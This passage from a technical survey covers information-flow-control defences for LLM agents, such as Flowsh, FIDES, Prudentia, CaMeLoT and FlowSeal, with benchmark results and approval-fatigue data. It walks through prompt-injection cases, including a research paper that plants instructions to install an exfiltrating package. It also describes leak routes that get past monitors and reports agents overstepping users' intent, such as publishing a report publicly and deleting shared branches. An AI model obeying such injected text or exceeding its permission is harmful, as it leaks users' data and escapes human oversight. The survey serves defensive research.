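ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊕ ℓ(arguments) ⊕ ℓ(f₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(fₘ) ⊕ ℓ(e₁) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(eₙ).

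A command's arguments have their own label only when the agent passes text in variables, as FIDES does. If a command downloads a script from an untrusted site and runs it, the site's label makes the whole command untrusted, along with everything the script prints or writes.

The monitor's records go into a buffer, which could overflow if a command opened files very quickly. Flowsh therefore pauses the command when the buffer is three-quarters full and resumes it after reading most of the records. If a record is still lost, Flowsh assigns the most restrictive label, because the command may have read any file.

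### Labels stored with files

Flowsh stores each file's label in the file's inode, the filesystem's record of the file. The inode is the same whichever path a program uses, so opening the file through a link doesn't remove the label. The label also survives a restart. If an agent saves text from a web page to a file, any command that reads the file in a later session becomes untrusted.

When a command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the old label with the command's label, so adding a trusted line to an untrusted file doesn't make the file trusted. File names can carry information too, so each directory has a separate label for the names in it. Commands inside the sandbox can't change these labels, but other programs on the user's computer can. The agent's own file tools don't go through the shell, so they need to use Flowsh's library to read and update the labels.

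Files with no stored label get a default label. In their tests, Kim and colleagues set this default to untrusted and readable only by the user, so a missing label causes extra approval requests rather than leaks.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also passes marks from a program to a file and on to a later, unrelated program. In one test, the monitor reconstructed such a chain that the agent's own log had not recorded. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2–3.5%, but it only observes and doesn't block anything. One version attaches its marks to the kernel's in-memory copy of the inode, so they disappear when the kernel discards that copy, whereas Flowsh writes its labels to disk.

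### Why network requests can't wait

Flowsh can check file changes after a command finishes because it can still discard them. The user also decides once, based on the actual changes, instead of repeatedly guessing what a command might do.

In Flowsh, the user has to accept or reject all of a command's file changes together. Suppose a command renames a file and updates its path in a protected settings file. If Flowsh applied only the permitted rename, the settings would point to a file that no longer existed.

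A network request can't be taken back once a server has received it, so Flowsh has to check it before it is sent. Before each check, Flowsh pauses the command and reads any file records it hasn't read yet, in case the command has just opened something confidential. The check also covers requests that only fetch a page, because their addresses can leak data, as in EchoLeak.

If the policy forbids a request, the proxy doesn't send it, and the command continues without a reply. The agent's result includes the destination Flowsh blocked and an approval number. If the agent needs the connection, it passes this number with its next command, and Flowsh asks the user for approval before running that command. The approval covers data with that label going to that destination, and expires when the command ends.

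YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, also holds back file changes for review, but it controls secrets when a program tries to read them, on the reasoning that an agent can't forget a secret it has read. Flowsh lets a command read the secret and intervenes only if the data might go somewhere it shouldn't, so a command can search private files without approval as long as the results stay on the computer.

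### An instruction hidden in a research paper

In Kim and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with their own project. The comparison involves the project's confidential design document and papers written by strangers. One paper, `acme.pdf`, contains instructions to install a package called `acme-compare` and use it for the comparison. Installing the package puts the attacker's code in a protected directory. Running the package on the design document sends the document to the attacker's server.

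The next table applies the settings from their tests to an agent that reads everything into its context. Only the research team may read the design document.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Permitted readers | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for papers and download them | untrusted | everyone | no |
| Read the design document | untrusted | research team | no |
| Extract the papers' text | untrusted | research team | no |
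| Install `acme-compare` | untrusted | research team | yes |
| Run it on the design document | untrusted | research team | yes |

Flowsh asks for confirmation because untrusted text may have influenced the installation and because the design document may leave the team. It doesn't recognise the package as malicious, and would ask in the same way about a harmless one. It would also ask if the agent went back to the web for another paper after reading the design document, since the request might contain confidential details.

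Other defences handle the same task differently:

| Defence | The user's comparison | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every command | Finishes after repeated approvals | Succeeds if the user approves the malicious commands too |
| Loose sandbox, which allows almost everything | Finishes without interruption | Succeeds |
| Strict sandbox, which blocks untrusted sites and confidential files | Can't finish | Fails |
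| Flowsh | Finishes | Fails unless the user approves it |

With command-by-command approval, the user sees the text of each command but isn't told that the last one will leak the document. Since users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, many would probably approve that command too. Flowsh prompts the user only about the risky steps, and can warn that protected files may change and confidential data may leak.

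### Fewer approval requests

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on two sets of tasks, running each task three times. One is Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark with 89 shell tasks. The other is a set of 17 office and research tasks that the researchers wrote, such as planning a week from chat messages or sorting GitHub issues.

The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with a simpler system that tracks only the agent's context and treats all shell output as untrusted and secret. The "standard" sandbox combines Claude Code's protected files with its default list of approved domains.

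In the first set of runs, a simulated approver rejected every call that an attack had influenced and approved all others.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
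| Context labels only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the loose sandbox, Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on knowledge tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench. The task completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points on knowledge tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

The size of the reduction depends on how the researchers counted. A loose sandbox normally runs shell commands without approval, but it can't guarantee that any of them is safe, so the researchers added an approval request before each one. The reduction is therefore measured against approving every command. The researchers also labeled the Terminal-Bench task files as trusted and public, which helped because a command that reads only such files, in a context that is also trusted and public, never needs approval.

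Flowsh failed six of the 51 runs on knowledge tasks. In all six, the agent skipped or restricted a necessary step involving untrusted material, such as opening a link in a GitHub issue. On Terminal-Bench, 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures were on tasks that needed a program to keep running in the background, which Flowsh doesn't allow.

### Attacks without an approver

For the attack tests, Kim and colleagues hid instructions in emails, web pages and other outside material used in the knowledge tasks. Eleven of the 19 attacks tried to change a file that would run code later, and the other eight tried to send private data to the attacker. Once the hidden text reached a model, the researchers let the attacker control everything that model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injection.

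The next table shows what happened when nobody was available to approve anything. The last column counts only runs in which the hidden text reached a model.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
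| Context labels only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed the most tasks among the defences that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more tasks of both kinds than Flowsh and stopped all but one of the 19 attacks, which succeeded in all three runs. But the attacks that stole data sent it to the attacker's own server, which a list of approved domains can block. The tests did not include an upload through an approved domain like the one in the Anthropic case, and the standard sandbox has no rule against such uploads.

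Almost all of Flowsh's failures on knowledge tasks came from mixing untrusted and private data. Without an approver, it completed all 24 runs whose data was all trusted or all public, but only six of the 27 that needed both untrusted and private data. The design-document example needed both.

In 39 of the 45 runs with an attack in the task and a simulated approver available, the first approval request was about the attack. A person using Flowsh would therefore have seen few harmless requests before the dangerous one.

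The monitoring slows shell calls, which took 0.4 to 1 second with Flowsh and less than 0.1 seconds in the loose sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens.

### What one label per command can't distinguish

Flowsh gives all the programs in a command the same label, and so can't tell which input affected which output. This leads to several kinds of over-tainting:

- **Unrelated programs.** If one program reads a private file and another then uploads a public one, Flowsh treats the upload as private.
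- **Order.** If a command writes a public summary and then opens a private file, the summary gets the private label. The network check does take order into account, because it uses the label at the moment of the request.
- **Opening and reading.** Opening a file counts as reading all of it, even if the program uses one line or none.
- **Sites with many authors.** Each server has one label, so Flowsh can't distinguish a trusted GitHub repository from a stranger's.

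An agent can avoid some of these problems by splitting its work into several commands, as long as the first command's output doesn't bring the private label back into the agent's context. Kim and colleagues note that tracking data inside each program would be more precise, but it would require separate analysis for each programming language and could slow the programs down.

Tether also runs commands in a sandbox, holds back their file changes and checks network requests, but it keeps a list of the files each process has read. When a process copies a file, the copy gets the original's label, and the agent's context label doesn't change. A script that reads one file and writes another still passes the label on, even if the two are unrelated, because the system calls don't show what happened inside the script.

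On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could trace and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. Seventeen of those 74 runs read secret files, for example with a command that opened them while searching the whole disk. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes and databases, which Tether can block but not follow. They also refined their policy using runs from these benchmarks, so the false-alarm rate could be higher elsewhere.

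Flowsh doesn't support background processes, direct communication between separate commands, or network traffic over UDP, which some newer web connections use. Its approval requests can list the affected files and destinations, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this information helps people make better decisions.

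## Checking actions and asking for human approval

When a tool call fails the policy engine's check, the program can block it, let the agent try another approach, or ask a person to approve it.

### Rules for each tool and argument

Kolluri and colleagues write a policy as a set of limits, one for the decision to call the tool and one for each argument. If ℓ is the label of the context in which the agent chose the call, and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, the call complies when

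ℓ → π, and ℓᵢ → πᵢ for every i.

Here π and πᵢ are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts, and the arrow means "may flow to", as in Denning's model. For a tool that sends email, the two basic rules set these limits:

| Part of the call | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Must be trusted | No limit |
| Recipient's address | Must be trusted | No limit |
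| Message body | No limit | Every recipient must be allowed to read it |

The address needs its own limit because, if the assistant copied it from an outsider's email, the outsider would choose who receives the message, even though the user asked the assistant to send it. The body can stay untrusted, so the assistant can send the manager a summary that a quarantined model wrote from outsiders' emails.

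Kolluri and colleagues sort tools into three groups. Tools that take consequential actions must satisfy the integrity rule. Tools that send data out must satisfy either rule. All other tools, such as those that scroll a web page, always run.

Sorting actions is harder when one tool can do many things. A browser's click tool, for example, may follow a link or delete an account. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its rule on the website that the action targets. The user lists the sites they trust and has accounts only on those. Any click, navigation or form submission aimed at a trusted site counts as consequential, because it might act through the user's account. An action that sends data to any site must also pass a confidentiality check. The design requires website operators to label the parts of their pages, and the paper tests it on 28 simulated sites with such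 labels.

Someone has to write these rules for every tool. Microsoft suggests deriving some of them from MCP's hints. A read-only tool could always run if it deals with no outside parties, and could otherwise run if all its arguments are public. A destructive tool might always need a person's review.

Checking only the current labels can miss a leak when a tool reads and sends data in one step. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so its context label permits the email. APPA therefore adds the label of the data the tool is expected to read before checking the call. It then checks the actual result before it enters the context.

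### Requiring both checks or either one

For a tool that sends data, the choice between "both" and "either" matters in two of four cases:

| Decision and recipient | May all recipients read the data? | Both rules required | Either rule required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trusted | No | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted | No | Blocked | Blocked |

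Requiring both gives the stronger guarantee that untrusted text never causes a message to be sent and private data never reaches a new reader. It also stops the agent from sharing a private file with a new colleague when the user asks it to, unless a person approves the call.

The either-or rule allows that request. It lets data reach someone who isn't a permitted reader only when the decision and the recipient are both trusted. An injected instruction would make the decision untrusted, so it can't cause such a release. It can still make the agent send an unwanted message to people who were already allowed to read the contents.

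This protects the decision to send and the choice of recipient, but not necessarily the contents. In the earlier example of Alice's notes, the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, and an injection makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply. The decision to send and the address are both trusted, so an either-or rule with no limit on the body would allow the notes to be sent to the attacker. To prevent this, the policy must require a trusted body or also apply the confidentiality rule.

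Microsoft's sample rule for posting in a Teams channel shows how an either-or rule runs in practice:

1. If the agent composed the call in a trusted context, the program allows it.
2. Otherwise, the program looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the message's permitted readers. If every member may read the message, it allows the call.
3. If some members may not, it asks the user and identifies the people who would newly see the message.

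Suppose an agent with untrusted content in its context tries to send a message to a channel with three members, but only two of them are allowed to read it. The user then sees a question about the third member, which is easier to judge than a request to approve "send message".

### After a failed check

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer chooses whether a failed check blocks the call or sends it to a person. Blocking is safe but may leave the task unfinished, and trying the same call again won't help. As Kravchenko and colleagues prove for APPA, no amount of further reading can clear a failed trust or recipient check, because reading only makes the context's label more restrictive. APPA instead tells the agent which of four remedies could apply:

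- **Complete a missing step.** Some rules require an earlier action, and the agent can go back and take it.
- **Get a ruling on this call.** A person, a fixed rule or a second model may authorise it, within limits that the developer set beforehand.
- **Clean the data.** An approved program removes the secrets, and the cleaned copy gets a less restrictive label.
- **Read in isolation.** A temporary copy of the conversation reads the risky text and returns an answer in a restricted form, so the main conversation keeps its label. The text can still influence which of the permitted answers comes back.

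With APPA's checks on, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across two sets of tasks, one built by the researchers. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its work, depending on the test.

When an action is blocked, an agent can also look for another route without asking a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model reviews risky actions instead of the user. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks a person. If nobody is available, it stops the agent.

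When an action fails, an agent may try another route that is riskier than the first. In an incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A label check would treat the public site like any other destination, provided that the check covers every tool the agent could use.

### Approving an action or endorsing data

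A person can resolve a failed check by approving the action or by endorsing the data behind it. Kolluri and colleagues compare the two using a harmless but untrusted email that lists ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. If the user endorses the email instead, the program relabels it as trusted, the context stays trusted, and the agent carries out all ten items after asking the user once.

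Endorsing an email is riskier than approving each action separately if the email is malicious. Suppose one of the ten items tells the agent to send a private file to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user would see that request and could refuse it. After an endorsement, the integrity rule allows the call, and under an either-or rule the agent can then send the file. So the user has to judge the whole email before endorsing it, including any text the attacker has hidden from human readers.

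Approvals vary in scope. In APPA, a ruling covers one exact call and changes no labels, so the next call needs its own ruling. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, similarly ties each release of private data to one actor, one destination and the exact content. The coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users either approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

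The confirmations in Motwani's memory experiment fall in between. The user endorses a single value, such as an account number, and the agent can keep using it.

Declassification is the equivalent of endorsement for private data. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent, Prudentia, request declassification but decided against it. Whether private information may be shared depends heavily on the situation, and the user can judge that better when reviewing a specific tool call. For example, a user might be willing to send sales figures to one colleague but not another, and declassifying them would allow both.

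### Prudentia and the number of approvals

Prudentia's planner can see the labels and policies, and is instructed to keep the number of approvals as low as possible. Before reading an untrusted variable, it estimates how many consequential calls will follow. If it expects more than one, it asks the user to endorse the variable. Otherwise, it reads the variable without an endorsement, and the user approves the consequential call if there is one. The planner also tries to finish any other consequential calls before its context becomes untrusted. It chooses whether to ask for an endorsement, but a policy check outside the model determines whether a call needs approval.

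Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy in two ways. Approval load is the total number of calls that break the policy across the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k such calls each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, and its TCR@1 is 50%. Failed tasks don't add to the load because the researchers assume a person would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent.

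They argue that earlier studies compared defences unfairly, by testing defended agents with no human approvals (TCR@0) against undefended agents that could act without limit. With o3-mini, this comparison makes the policy checks seem to reduce task completion sharply, because the basic agent completes 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks without checks and 35.5% with them. But many products, such as GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, ask the user before anything that isn't read-only. A basic agent that has to ask before every consequential action completes only 24.3% of tasks without help, so the checks add 11 percentage points compared with that agent.

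The argument applies to people who would otherwise approve each action. For someone who has switched approvals off, the earlier comparison still applies, because the checks would add interruptions where there are now none.

The next table shows the approval load on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs. Brackets show the share of tasks completed with unlimited approvals.

| Model | Basic, asks before every consequential action | Basic with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
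|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 39.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (62.5%) | 32.4 (62.5%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 16.4 (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 40.4 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

The paper's headline figures come from the two smaller reasoning models. With no approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES using o3-mini. Using o4-mini, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. With GPT-5, the approval load fell by a factor of 5.7. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES, although it also completed more tasks when approvals were unlimited. The design seems to depend on a model that can plan several steps ahead.

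With GPT-5, one approval per task was enough for nearly everything Prudentia could do:

| Approvals allowed per task | Basic, asks before every consequential action | Basic with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 72.7% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Unlimited | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

Prudentia's gains come from two parts of its design. On tasks where one fixed sequence of calls always works, avoiding unnecessary variable reads raised task completion without approvals by up to 25% compared with FIDES. On tasks where the next step depends on untrusted text, choosing between endorsement and approval cut the load on the user by a factor of up to 2.5.

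On the browser benchmark WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.7 per task because every click and keystroke counted as consequential. Zverev and colleagues used a similar measure for SPIDES. They compared it with two earlier browser defences, which they extended to give the same guarantees. With up to eight approvals allowed, SPIDES completed more tasks than either defence on all five models tested.

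All these counts assume a perfect approver, who accepts every harmless call and stops every call that comes from an injection.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Real approvers are much less reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users pay less attention as they see more permission prompts. The 93% acceptance rate for these prompts doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a rate of 97%, but reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

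Anthropic also had a research company test directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. The 1,053 participants were hired for a coding study and weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

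The testers were working in an artificial environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the decline within a session suggests that asking for approval less often, as Prudentia and Flowsh do, would help. It wouldn't be enough by itself, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on files clear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that developers review approval requests less closely if they watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary. Only 20% of the developers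 logged or audited what their agents did.

Labels could make approval prompts more informative, as in Microsoft's prompt about new readers, but no published test shows whether people would catch more attacks if the prompt also explained where the data came from and who would receive it. In Anthropic's test, most testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous even without that information.

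Replacing the human approver with a model avoids fatigue, but the model still makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. This also means it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up, which a provenance label would record.

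Labels can't detect when an agent misunderstands its user. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude starts deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. If no untrusted text was involved, the integrity rule would allow the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit and propose their checks as a replacement only for approvals that guard against attacks.

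### Checking a whole plan with CaMeLoT

CaMeLoT, the plan checker that Nikolaou and colleagues presented in September 2026, can enforce rules about the order of steps as well as rules about untrusted arguments.

One example in CaMeLoT comes from a security operations centre, where an agent investigates alerts. The agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after requesting approval from the incident-response team. A check at the last tool call would find a missing request only after the agent had finished investigating. CaMeLoT finds it before the investigation starts by searching every path through the plan for one that disconnects the computer without a request. The planner can then add the missing step.

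Other rules require a later action. For instance, if the plan opens an incident ticket, every path must eventually resolve the ticket or pass it to the response team. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so they can't naturally express this.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts that the plan doesn't contain, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the generated plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. In the remaining 75, the two systems made the same decision 59 times:

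| Decision | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT allowed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL allowed it | 7 |

Most of the disagreements arose because CaMeL also checks who may read the data. CaMeLoT therefore can't replace CaMeL's run-time checks, but it can prevent a plan that would fail from starting.

In the security-centre test, the researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had picked rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT covers new kinds of rule but isn't a fair comparison of the two systems. CaMeLoT also caught the unsafe plans in all four further tests, where a model wrote the plans from requests meant to produce unsafe ones, for example by telling the agent to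 skip approval because time was short.

As tested, the approval rule requires the plan to request approval before cutting off the computer, but CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box and doesn't take the team's answer into account. A plan that requested approval and continued after a refusal would pass, so the approval tool itself has to stop the run when the team says no.

### Leaks without prompt injection

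An outsider can sometimes get private data from an agent just by asking in a way the agent doesn't recognise as a request for it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times. In each scenario, an agent holds somebody's sensitive records, such as a medical diagnosis, and another person tries to obtain them without permission. The main measure is the share of sensitive items that leak.

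One defence is a detailed prompt that tells the model to verify identities and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. It kept leaks to 3% or less against older attacks. Three new attacks disguised the disclosure as ordinary work, and they leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the items. The model followed its instructions about requests for information but didn't classify the new attacks as such requests.

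Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, uses a program outside the agent's model to decide when to check an action. The program labels records by owner and tracks which ones the agent has read. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something with an unknown recipient, the program sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate model, which never sees the conversation and answers only whether the text is safe or reveals something protected. Leaks from the three attacks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt and 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

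The separate model is in effect an automatic declassifier, and the results depend on it. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that refused every such message, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that accepted every message, 24.9% of items leaked, up from 0.5% in the same test. Their proof of confidentiality holds only if the model never wrongly classifies a message as safe. The study excluded prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether text planted in a proposed message could cause the model to misclassify it.

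FlowSeal also withheld data that it should have shared. In a version of the test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent shared only 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run against 0.92 to 1.01. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, so some of the sharing probably failed after the owner had consented.

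## What the guarantees cover and how to test them

Costa and colleagues showed that an agent that checks labels before every tool call can satisfy a property called explicit secrecy, which roughly means that its actions don't copy secret data to places where outsiders can see it. TaintDroid and some web browsers rely on the same property.

### Explicit secrecy

The definition treats everything the agent's tools can read or write as one data store, d. Each item in the store is either public or secret, and an outsider sees every change to the public items. Two stores look the same to the outsider if their public items match, which Costa and colleagues write as d₁ =L d₂ (L stands for low confidentiality). A fixed sequence of tool calls turns one store into another, so it acts as a function g. The sequence satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two stores,

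d₁ =L d₂ implies g(d₁) =L g(d₂).

Suppose two mailboxes are identical except for one secret email, which gives a salary of £40,000 in the first and £50,000 in the second. If the agent reads the mailbox and then posts the user's office hours on their public web page, the page looks the same in both cases, and the sequence of calls passes. If one of the calls publishes the secret email, the pages differ, and the sequence fails.

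The function g includes the arguments of each call. If a model reads the salary and copies it into a message, the figure becomes a fixed part of g, so you couldn't detect the leak from the formula alone. The confidentiality rule covers this case because the message carries the label of everything the model has read.

### What an outsider can still infer

A secret can also leak by affecting which calls the agent makes. Suppose the agent visits a mortgage lender's website only if the salary is above £45,000. The sequence of calls passes the policy check with or without the visit, but the lender learns something about the salary from the visit. Costa and colleagues do not prevent such leaks, or leaks through timing and the size of network packets.

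A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover the choice of calls. It requires the agent's public effects to be the same whatever the secret data is. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because once an agent had called any tool that may read secret data, it could no longer call one that may change public data. For example, an assistant that had opened the user's inbox couldn't then post the office hours. Štorek and colleagues add that any token a model reads may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that requires zero flow is either too conservative or takes too much computation.

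*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language for agents with a slightly weaker guarantee that still allows useful work. Secret data may affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that the public sees. The proof, checked in Lean, covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. Programs can read risky text in a separate conversation, so the main conversation keeps its label. They can also endorse untrusted data without weakening the protection of secrets.

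On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Endorsement accounts for some of the new agent's score. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 runs when it could endorse data and 30 when it couldn't.

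Whether a program finishes reveals only one bit of information, but an attacker who can repeat the run can collect more. CaMeL retries failed plans in an outer loop that its labels don't cover. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, an attacker could use this loop to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantees depend on correct labels. A tool's result needs a label that covers everything the tool may have read, so whoever writes the label must know all of the tool's inputs. Some labels are guesses. For example, FIDES infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the email more widely.

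FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues assume the same of the tools' code. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions or malicious text that the user pastes into a request. *SPA* describes an agent with an optional mode that drops the assumption about descriptions. The planner uses only the request to decide what kinds of tool it needs, and a separate step matches these to the installed tools. The agent completed fewer tasks in this mode, mainly because the matching step often failed.

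Finally, the policies have to cover every harmful action. In their browser test, Kolluri and colleagues required a trusted context for clicking, typing and visiting an address, but let the agent scroll, hover, and open or close tabs freely. They considered this safe for sites like Reddit and GitLab, assuming that attackers can't change what those actions do. On a site where hovering over a form submits it, this policy would miss a harmful action.

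### Harm that remains

Even if every assumption holds, an attacker can falsify what the agent tells people. For example, FIDES may send a summary that an outsider's email has falsified. A policy that allowed only trusted messages would prevent this but also block every accurate summary of outside mail. The summary keeps its untrusted label, so the program could instead display a warning beside it.

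An attacker can also exploit a request to follow someone else's instructions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. In the *LLMbda* tests, this case accounted for both successful attacks out of 1,296 attempts. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack, but it couldn't make the genuine payment either. The same case accounted for one of the two successful attacks reported for CaMeL. The file is labelled untrusted, but the user has asked the agent to act on it. To stop the attack without blocking the task, the agent would have to recognise from the text that the payment is suspicious.

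The guarantees don't cover a model's own mistakes either, such as inventing a fact or misreading a request.

### How benchmark labels are chosen

Researchers who test a label-based defence on AgentDojo have to add the labels themselves. Costa and colleagues labelled every field that an injection task targets as untrusted, so their test couldn't reveal a missing label. They chose this over more realistic rules, such as trusting sender addresses that a mail server has authenticated, because they wanted a clear baseline.

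The rule could also raise or lower the number of harmless tasks the agent completes. It treats a field that no attack uses as trusted, even if a stranger could write in it, so the planner may see more than would be safe in practice. But it also treats the bodies of emails from colleagues, and even the names of Slack channels, as untrusted.

For the browser benchmark WASP, Kolluri and colleagues labeled each part of the page by who wrote it, trusting the site's own elements but not its users' posts. A developer could apply this rule to a real site without knowing the attacks in advance. But all of WASP's attacks are in posts or issues, so this test couldn't reveal a missing label either.

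### Misjudged attacks

With policy checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, all in Slack. It counted 14, all in travel, against a simpler planner that can pass variables along but never read them. Costa and colleagues examined the cases by hand and concluded that none was a real success. They found three kinds of misjudgement:

| What happened | Example | Why AgentDojo counted it |
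|---|---|---|
| The policy blocked the call | The agent tries to invite someone to the Slack workspace | AgentDojo checks whether the agent requested the call, even if it never ran |
| The policy allowed the action | The agent creates a calendar event with no participants | The attacker wanted the event, although it reveals nothing to anyone |
| The text changed but no action did | The agent tells the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit | The reply contains the attacker's sentence |

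Counting a blocked call as a success is a scoring error. Whether the other two kinds count as successes depends on what the defence is meant to prevent. An unwanted calendar event is a nuisance, and a planted recommendation may mislead the user, but FIDES's policies are meant only to control consequential actions and the spread of private data. The corrected count measures whether FIDES does this. A reader who wants to know how often an attacker gets anything at all also needs the uncorrected count.

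AgentDojo also scores some of the users' tasks incorrectly. The simpler planner can't read untrusted text, so it should fail every task that depends on such text, yet it passed some. When a user asked for the price of a New Year's gift, the planner couldn't see the payment descriptions, so it guessed that the only payment dated 1 January was the gift. In another task, the planner can't see the details of the bill it is supposed to pay, and AgentDojo counts doing nothing as a success.

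### What a low attack rate can hide

Some attacks fail for reasons that have nothing to do with labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. An agent that plans before reading anything untrusted will usually resist these attacks without checking a label, so only the other 47 combinations are a good test of the labels.

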